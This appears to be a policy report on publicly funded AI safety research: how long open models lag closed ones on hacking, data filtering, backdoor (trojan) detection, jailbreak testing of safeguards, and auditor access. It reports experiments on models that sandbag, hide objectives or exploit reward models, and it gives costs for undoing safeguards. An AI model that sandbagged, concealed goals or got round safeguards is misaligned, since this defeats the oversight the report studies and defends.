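The estimate applies to the best open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the leader at the time. UK AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be shorter than it measured. A long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5, although extra attempts are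 of little help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, models four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Progress is also uneven, and in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. On the new estimate, open models of similar ability would have been due between August and November 2026. However, UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

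### Which results are still useful when they appear?

A grant can easily outlast the runway. Suppose a developer releases a closed model with a new hacking skill, and a research team applies to UK AISI's Challenge Fund the same day to study it. If UK AISI meets its targets and the project takes six months, the timetable looks like this:

| Event | Months after the closed model's release |
|---|---|
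| UK AISI approves the grant | About 2 |
| The team starts work | 2½ to 3 |
| A comparable open-weight model appears, on the 2026 estimate | 4 to 7 |
| A comparable open-weight model appears, on the 2025 estimate | 6 to 10 |
| The project ends | 8½ to 9 |

The team had some chance of finishing in time with the 2025 lag, but with the 2026 lag it finishes one and a half to five months late, not counting time to write up the results. The Alignment Project would have been slower still, because applicants waited more than five months for awards. Even a four-month project would have ended more than nine months after the deadline for outlines.

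RAND's cyberattack trial shows the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, RAND collected its data between September and January, and the report came out on 28 May 2026, more than nine months after the model's release. If open models lagged GPT-5 by four to seven months, comparable ones would have appeared between December 2025 and March 2026. Even with a lag of six to ten months, they would have appeared between February and June. UK AISI, as the client, may have seen the findings earlier, but other governments and the public had to wait for the report.

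Much of the delay comes from preparation that does not depend on the model. A funder can pay a team to design the tasks, get ethical approval and test the procedure in advance, then run the study when an important model appears. If the study took two months, the results could be ready in less than the shortest estimated lag. The team would need a standing contract and prompt access to the model. UK AISI's own staff have "priority access to top models", so they are probably better placed than grant-holders to do quick checks of a new release.

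A finding that models can do something stays accurate for longer than a finding that they can't. Leading models can almost certainly find any kind of software flaw that a model could find in 2025, but novices may succeed with 2026 models at tasks they failed with 2025 models. Anyone who cites the trials by RAND or Active Site as reassurance should therefore give the date of the models along with the result.

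The control groups' results will go out of date more slowly, because they don't depend on which model was tested. Hong and colleagues found that 55% of beginners could learn to grow human cells with only the internet, far more than the researchers had expected. A later trial could use that figure to plan how many participants it needs, but it would still need its own control group, because its recruits and equipment would differ.

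Test materials can also remain useful for years if someone maintains them. UK AISI was able to compare 2026 models with older ones because it had kept a set of tasks it had given the older models. The flaws and software from the AI Cyber Challenge could be used in a similar way, at least until developers train models on them.

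## What has publicly funded research shown about risk mitigations?

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data protects against tampering much better than adding safeguards after training, but someone with the right documents can undo the effect with less than $100 of computing. Publicly supported research has also produced detectors for sabotaged models, which scored perfectly on one set of models but, in the worst case, no better than guessing on another. UK AISI's experts now need much longer to get past the safeguards on some closed models, although they have succeeded on every system they have tested.

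### What does it mean for a mitigation to work?

A mitigation may stop someone who can only type questions into a website, but not someone who has the model's weights. A study therefore has to specify the attacker's access, skill and data, and report how much time and money that attacker needs to defeat the mitigation. A safeguard that costs $50 to defeat may deter a casual user, but it won't deter a well-funded group.

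How much a safeguard reduces a model's usefulness also matters. A model that refuses every question about viruses denies help to nurses as well as terrorists. Researchers measure this loss by running the same general tests on the model with and without the safeguard.

Safeguards can become less effective over time even if the model doesn't change, partly because computing gets cheaper and people share ways around them. A developer can respond by updating a closed model, but can't update the open-weight copies people already have.

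UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. That May it added an example safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Where the measure acts | Examples | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out documents on dangerous topics | It lasts until someone trains the model on the missing material |
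| Model | Refusal training; unlearning | A little further training usually undoes it |
| Deployed system | Filters on questions and answers, monitoring, user screening | People can run the model without it |
| Society | Controls on dangerous materials, more secure software, vaccines | It still works |

A filter on one open-weight model protects the public only until someone releases an equally capable model without one. The cost of filtering therefore matters almost as much as how well it works, because developers are more likely to adopt a cheap method.

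### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping text about biological threats out of a model's training data prevents it from gaining knowledge of them. Seven of the ten researchers listed UK AISI as an affiliation, and the other three worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The study was therefore a collaboration between government and outside researchers, not a grant to outsiders.

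The filter worked in up to three steps:

1. A language model went through a collection of scientific papers related to biological threats and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of them, which made up about 92% of the main training collection.
3. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, judged the remaining documents and removed the ones it considered risky. A stricter version of the filter skipped this step and removed them all.

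Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the full collection of text and others on a filtered one. They trained each model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, when random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and built a second version of the test in which the model could not compare the options.

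On that second version, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one 24%, about the same as guessing. On the cleaned multiple-choice test, the scores were 43% and 35%, so the filter removed less than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The average score on general tests barely changed, falling from 56.1% to 55.5%.

More importantly, the filtered models resisted tampering. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the kind of papers that the filter had removed, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, but it left the filter's effect intact. This is useful in practice because a hospital or company that adapts a model to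 its own work could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

However, the 305 million tokens in the longest attack were only about 0.06% of the text used to train the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat an attack of this size as enough to recover the lost performance. They estimate that it takes about ten hours on one high-end processor and costs less than $100.

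O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much computing but argue that the documents may be harder to obtain. The collection they used and its tests cost its creators more than $200,000. They suggest that a suitable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This argument is reasonable for specialised knowledge that is hard to find, but it is weaker where the documents are already public or where one group can assemble and share them.

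The filter also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, which the model could then use. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied documents and trained the model further. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model. That is probably true of a single fact, but less so of a long project in which the model explains and connects many documents.

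Training models on false biology to strengthen the filter did not work, and it often raised their scores on the test. Filtering also seems better at removing precise knowledge than at changing behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some toxic text to recognise and reject it.

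### Does filtering work on other models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and had limited abilities. Maiwald and colleagues, a team of UK AISI staff and outside researchers, studied specialised biological models instead. They used a publicly funded British supercomputer to train versions of ESM-2, a model that learns to predict missing parts of protein sequences. The versions had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and the team left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them.

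The filter mainly reduced performance on viral proteins. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins from the smallest size to the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins. The effect varied among virus families. One family accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's performance loss on the basic prediction task, and for some others the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

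Undoing the filter on the largest model took 12 to 20 hours of processor time and cost $47 to $79. The missing protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would not face the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues relied on. The team withheld its models and fine-tuning code because of this risk.

The cost of recovery did rise with model size. The largest model had about 4.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and recovery took three to six times as much computing. If the cost kept growing roughly in proportion to size, it would reach $80,000 only in a model with about 3 trillion parameters. That estimate extrapolates far from two models, but it suggests that size alone won't make filtering secure for biological models, which are usually small.

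Attackers also need skill to retrain a model, but they may need less of it than before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, and that data filters slow attackers down but don't stop them. A study that measures only computing costs could therefore miss the main change in who can carry out an attack.

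*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, combined filtering with active suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the method took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The method also made the model somewhat worse at answering questions on biology, the subject closest to medicine.

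That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text the model was originally trained on. The advantage over filtering grew steadily with model size, from about three times in the smallest model. The number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone did not grow with model size, although it did in the protein models. Finding out whether filters get harder to undo in larger language models would require training much bigger ones from scratch. Few university groups can afford that, so it would be a good use of public computing.

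### Detecting sabotaged models

TrojAI, a programme funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, dealt with attackers who tamper with a model before the user receives it, whereas filtering is meant to stop users from misusing a model. These attackers plant a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A sabotaged security program, for instance, might detect ordinary intrusions but ignore any traffic that carries a secret mark. Normal testing would miss this because the testers would not know what mark to include.

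*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the programme, which began in 2020. Teams from companies and universities built detectors. NIST and other evaluators trained large sets of clean and sabotaged models, gave the teams some for practice and kept the rest secret. NIST then ran each detector on the secret models, using offline machines, and published the scores. Over several years, the test rounds moved from image classifiers to language models. This arrangement has an advantage over the EU's plan to keep its new tests private, because outsiders could study the practice models and submit their own detectors, but nobody could tune a detector to the secret models.

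The two approaches that worked best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large models, where the traces of a trojan are faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to reconstruct the input that would cause it. It was arguably the more successful of the two, especially on larger models, but it needs far more computation.

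The evaluators scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen sabotaged model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5.

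Twelve models is a small sample, and the same weakness did not appear in every test. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the triggers were less reliable. But a saboteur doesn't always need a reliable trigger, because an occasional failure may be enough if a system handles thousands of requests a day. A detector with a perfect score can therefore recognise the kind of sabotage in the test, but it could still pass a model sabotaged in a different way.

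False alarms were also a problem. A model trained on images in which most cows stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans. They make it hard to tell whether someone sabotaged a model or trained it badly, although a buyer would want to know about the weakness either way.

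Removing trojans is still an unsolved problem. The programme's methods could make triggers less effective, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean. Ordinary safety training is not dependable either. Reese and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it failed to remove hidden behaviour and sometimes taught models to conceal it better. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because the number of possible triggers is so large. Sabotage may also be easier than people had assumed, according to research on poisoned training data that UK AISI published in October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

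Combining detectors from several teams gave better results on the test models than combining several from one team, although the advantage was less consistent on a further set that the evaluators had held back. The teams' different methods made different mistakes, which is a reason to fund several groups to work on the same problem.

### Interpretability

A 2026 result from TrojAI shows why interpretability, the one example NTIA named, is attractive but not yet enough.

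The evaluators used linear probes, which are simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model turns the input into a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, giving a score of *w*·*h* + *b*. Researchers choose the weights using examples in which the trojan is active and examples in which it is not. If a formula this simple can separate the two, the model's internal activity contains a clear sign of the hidden behaviour.

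The probes usually detected the trojans. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best probe for each trojan scored 0.935 on average, and half of these probes scored above 0.99. The trojans were generally detectable by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers, so a probe could raise an alarm before a harmful response reached anyone.

The probes' average score depended on how the saboteur had trained the trojan. It was 0.998 if the unwanted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. The researchers also needed labelled examples of each trojan to train its probe, so they were detecting behaviour they already knew about. Finding an unknown trojan is much harder. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into separate concepts without labelled examples, struggled to isolate individual trojans.

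The evaluators also worked on making reconstructed triggers understandable to people. In a 2024 competition, they produced pictures of the triggers hidden in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. People identified a clownfish 92% of the time but an apple only 3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The method still had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition. Interpretability can help an investigator who already suspects a particular problem, but a government could not yet use it to certify that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

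### Safeguards on closed models

UK AISI regularly tests the safeguards around closed models. This research is done in-house rather than by outside groups, but it provides the best public measurements of whether those safeguards are improving. The testers look for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the testers found one in every system they tested.

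More encouragingly, experts needed 40 times as long to do this for requests about biological misuse with one model as with another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

This is progress, but the comparison covers only two models and one type of harm. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that protection still varies between companies. The time specialists need is also a poor guide to how long other attackers would take. A novice working alone might never succeed, while someone who copies a published technique could succeed in minutes if the developer hasn't yet fixed the problem.

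Automation could make the hours experts need to defeat a safeguard a less useful measure of its strength. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. Later measurements should therefore report how much computing an automated search needs as well as the hours of human work. Otherwise, a safeguard that is slow for a person to defeat could appear stronger than it is.

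Even an excellent safeguard on a closed model protects the public only until open models gain the same capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now estimates this delay at four to seven months for hacking. The delay is most valuable if governments use it to strengthen defences that don't depend on the model.

### How the aims of Safeguarded AI changed

ARIA, a British public research agency, has moved Safeguarded AI, its largest AI safety effort, towards such defences. The programme began with £59 million. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* described its aim as providing "quantitative safety guarantees". The central idea was a gatekeeper system that would check another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of safety. It would allow an action only with a proof that the risk was low enough.

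A proof would be much stronger evidence than a test. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. However, a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and it is far easier to define correct behaviour for software than to define safety for an AI acting in a hospital or an economy.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose version of this system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for fine-tuning models into tools for writing and checking proofs. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time to use a gatekeeper, so ARIA decided to focus on making society more resilient.

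ARIA (2025) said in November that it would focus on securing critical software, because researchers can test ideas faster in software than in most other fields and because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on internet connections. It also cited an earlier DARPA programme as evidence that software with a formal proof of correctness can be much more secure. Writing such proofs by hand is slow and expensive, and ARIA hopes AI can make it faster and cheaper.

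ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The agency says the targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Proofs could catch faulty software repairs like those that passed the automatic checks in follow-up work on DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, but only if the specification covered whatever the repair broke.

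The change of direction makes sense because secure software protects people from attackers using any model, open or closed, and doesn't require international agreement. But ARIA has given up the original programme's important aim of limiting what a powerful AI could do. The new programme mainly limits the damage from one kind of attack, and better software won't stop someone from using a model to plan a biological attack. The eight projects are also experiments and have not yet shown that AI can produce these proofs at the scale ARIA wants.

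### The Alignment Project

There is not yet enough evidence to judge the Alignment Project. Its unusually broad research agenda includes interpretability, benchmark design, game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. Some of the theoretical topics concern how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. For example, complexity theorists study how someone with limited computing power can check the work of someone with far more. A similar method might let people check AI answers they could not produce themselves.

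By late October 2026, eight months after the awards, AISI's public list of updates included no findings from the funded researchers. Teams may have published papers on their own, and many results are not due until 2028 because the longest projects can run for two years.

The theoretical projects may also not affect safety until after their grants end. A proof that a supervision method works will depend on assumptions about how the AI behaves, such as that it can reliably spot another system's mistakes. Someone then has to test those assumptions on capable models, which may require access that a mathematician's grant does not provide.

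## What access to models does this research need?

The access a researcher needs depends on the question. A paying customer can test how readily a chatbot gives harmful advice. Finding out whether a model has a hidden ability usually requires training it further, and tracing a fault to its cause may require the developer's own records. A grant does not by itself provide any of this access to a closed model, and a test run with too little access is much less useful to the government that funded it.

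### The levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what researchers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It grades access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or the ability to fine-tune, and white-box access gives full access to the internals.

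| Access | Grade | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Black-box | How easily can a customer get harmful help? | Is the model unable to help, or is a safeguard stopping it? |
| A version without safeguards | Black-box | What can the model do when nothing makes it refuse? | Is the model doing its best? |
| The model's written reasoning | Black-box | Did the model write that it would fail on purpose? | Does it have aims that it does not write down? |
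| Fine-tuning and word probabilities | Grey-box | How much ability returns after a little more training? | Which internal process produces the behaviour? |
| Weights and internal activity | White-box | Does the model's internal activity contain a sign of deception? | Which training data taught it to deceive? |
| Training records | Information about the model | Did the developer's data or methods cause the fault? | How much would the model help a novice? |

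Researchers who can use a version of the model without safeguards avoid the refusals that slowed participants in RAND's cyberattack trial. Access to word probabilities makes tests more precise. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 10% of the time. A researcher who can see the probabilities can read off the 10% after asking once, while one who sees only the answers would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points even after asking 100 times (1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100)).

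Information about a model can change how researchers should interpret a result. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, looks less impressive if its training data contained many such drawings. Researchers also need to know which version they are testing, since a developer could test one version and release another. Those studying safeguards need even more detail. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their filters, along with information such as known weaknesses.

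Time is often the scarcest of the three. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, testers can find obvious flaws but can rarely design a new test or repeat a failed one. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model during testing.

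Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into Access Levels:

- **Level 1** provides black-box access, including versions without safeguards, with basic information and at least 20 business days. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- **Level 2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It suits models with much greater abilities than their predecessors.
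- **Level 3** adds full access to the internals, a breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more time. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

By this standard, the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of Level 1 on time alone. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide Level 2 access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

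### Is black-box access enough?

The debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which mainly argues that a tester who sees only outputs can find failures but cannot show that there are none, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A black-box tester also cannot examine the parts of a system separately, so a good filter may hide a dangerous model. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

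White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because the tester can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to work step by step towards an input that causes a failure. Casper and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, data and the results of internal tests. They concluded that auditors should always disclose what access they had, since a clean result from a weak test might otherwise look like one from a strong test.

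*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box testing, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit. Such tests show how the actual system behaves, work on models of any design and expose fewer secrets. These advantages do not show when a researcher needs more access. Several experiments have since compared levels of access directly.

Che, Casper and colleagues, including UK AISI staff, report the clearest result in favour of deeper access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight methods to make a small open-weight model unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge. The most successful method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about chance. The best attack using prompts alone raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack that changed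 the model itself raised it to 66%. A tester who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Models that resisted tampering also tended to resist prompt attacks, so tampering tests are useful even for models whose weights will stay private.

Deeper access helped less when a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal activity. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

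Training on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore every sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still struggled to tell them apart. A government that wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, so fine-tuning access would be valuable even without a reliable sandbagging detector. But these models had learned to underperform based on a simple password, and training might work less well on a model that underperformed for its own reasons.

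Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which training data probably helped investigators more than the model's weights did. Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the cause of the model's behavior, one of them after 90 minutes of work by a single researcher. One of the three successful teams used only prompts and the training data in practice. The fourth team could only send prompts, and it failed. Anthropic cautions that this was one experiment with four teams, and that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the fault.

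The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 open-weight models and had an AI agent investigate, giving it a different tool each time. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the models' internals did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on harder ones they often made no difference or hurt performance.

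That result partly reflects the limits of the investigating agent, a small model that often ignored or misread useful evidence. A human specialist might have got more from the same tools. The winning method was technically black-box, but it required making the model continue raw text, which customers can't do in a commercial product's chat window.

More access does not always produce a better test. On present evidence, a researcher measuring ability should ask first for a version without safeguards and for fine-tuning access, and one investigating why a model behaves strangely should ask for training records. The case for examining internal activity is weaker, although better tools could strengthen it.

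### Why developers withhold access

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights. By early 2025, the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief could run a stolen copy without its safeguards. Designs and training methods are valuable too. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked method could save a rival a lot of money. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its internal structure.

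Training data may include private material from users of the developer's other services, and data protection law can forbid the developer to share that material. A version of the model that never refuses would help a malicious evaluator, and details of a filter would help anyone trying to evade it. Supervising outside researchers also takes staff time.

Other motives for restricting access deserve less sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims. The risk of leaks from researchers should also be compared with the risk from the developer's own employees. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit employees.

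### Deep access without handing over the weights

A developer can let researchers write their tests against a mock model and then run the code on the real one, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can also bring researchers on site. Casper and colleagues compare on-site access to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

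On-site work by outside researchers has become much more common in recent months. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026), Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. Six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether training encourages this (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

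Such work can help researchers answer questions that they could not answer even with a complete copy of the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger may also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings.

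But being on site does not guarantee access to everything researchers need to see. Apollo has said that OpenAI narrowed access during the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

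### Keeping both the model and the test private

Evaluators also need to keep their questions and scoring methods secret. The questions must stay out of training data, and those about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows the scoring method can tune its model to the test, much as Volkswagen wrote software that recognised official emissions tests.

Bucknall and colleagues say there is a privacy problem when an evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private, for example to be assured that the tests stay within agreed limits. Protecting only one side will not solve a mutual privacy problem.

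The usual arrangement, in which evaluators send questions to the developer's servers, protects only the developer. It may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has no way to check. One solution is a neutral intermediary that both sides trust with their secrets. Another is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose contents even the operator of the machine cannot read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how an evaluation in one works:

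1. The two sides agree on a test. If their programs need to fit together, each can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to work with.
2. One side starts the enclave on a rented machine. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The side that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.
3. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that derives from secret numbers built into the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to. Any alteration would change the fingerprint.
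4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions and any scoring code. Both use encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it. It then shuts down, which destroys the key.

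Trask and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used safety questions that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. This went considerably further than a 2024 trial by the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) explains that the earlier trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

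The new pilot still required AVERI to trust Google. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them, and Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also verified the fingerprint, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. The arrangement is therefore more convincing as protection against accidental leaks than against a dishonest developer. An independent cloud provider and verifier would make it stronger.

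It was also unknown in 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). The pilot ran on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these processors, and linking many enclaves securely is still future work. Enclaves add less than 5% to the computing needed. Most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review, and standard contracts and software could reduce both. The pilot only put questions to the model and judged its answers, so it has not yet shown that enclaves can give outsiders white-box access.

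### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by studying an open-weight model. They can fine-tune it, examine its internals and run it on their own machines, which keeps their questions private. Other scientists can also repeat the work. Both the sandbagging contest and AuditBench used versions of Meta's Llama 3.3. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released an open copy of Anthropic's model with the hidden objective so that outsiders could practise on it.

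Open models are good for developing methods and for measuring what an attacker can already download. They are a poor guide to the newest closed models, which are some months ahead and might complete an attack that an open model cannot. Methods developed on open models may not work on closed ones either. IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, found that one way of detecting sabotage became much less effective on large models. Researchers also usually plant the faults in these experiments, and planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

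Researchers cannot answer some questions about closed models by studying open ones. Testing an open model does not show how well a closed model's filters, account screening and monitoring work, because these are separate from the closed model's weights. It also does not show what the closed model's developer put in the training data, or how the developer's staff use unreleased versions.

A funder can still use open models to ask less of developers. A team could spend most of a grant building and debugging a method on an open model, then use a few weeks of fine-tuning access to check the result on a closed one. That would take less of the developer's time and expose fewer of its secrets, but the team would still need the developer's consent unless it had a legal right to access.

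## Who decides whether outside researchers get access?

The developer usually decides whether an outside researcher can use a closed model. A public grant pays for the researcher's work but gives no right of access. RAND's publicly funded cyberattack trial used models that still refused some requests, while the partly industry-funded laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers. RAND may have preferred ordinary models, since real beginners run into refusals too. But a government that wants its grant-holders to test a model without safeguards has to get the developer's agreement or use legal powers.

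### Routes to a closed model

The simplest way to get access is through a developer's own programme. OpenAI and Anthropic both give outside researchers free credits, which reduce the cost of black-box testing but generally buy access to the same model that customers use. A few organisations get much deeper access, as METR has at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI. The company decides who gets access, what they can see and for how long, and it can change those decisions later. When OpenAI narrowed Apollo's access partway through the pilot, Apollo had no one to appeal to.

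A government institute can also arrange access for outside researchers. UK AISI and its US counterpart have agreements with developers to test models before release, but a grant from UK AISI doesn't make the recipient a party to those agreements. An institute could bring outside researchers onto its staff for a few months, or use its own access to run their code and send back the scores. Running the code itself exposes fewer of the developer's secrets and requires less vetting, but the institute sees the results first, and the arrangement works only while the developer is willing to cooperate with the institute.

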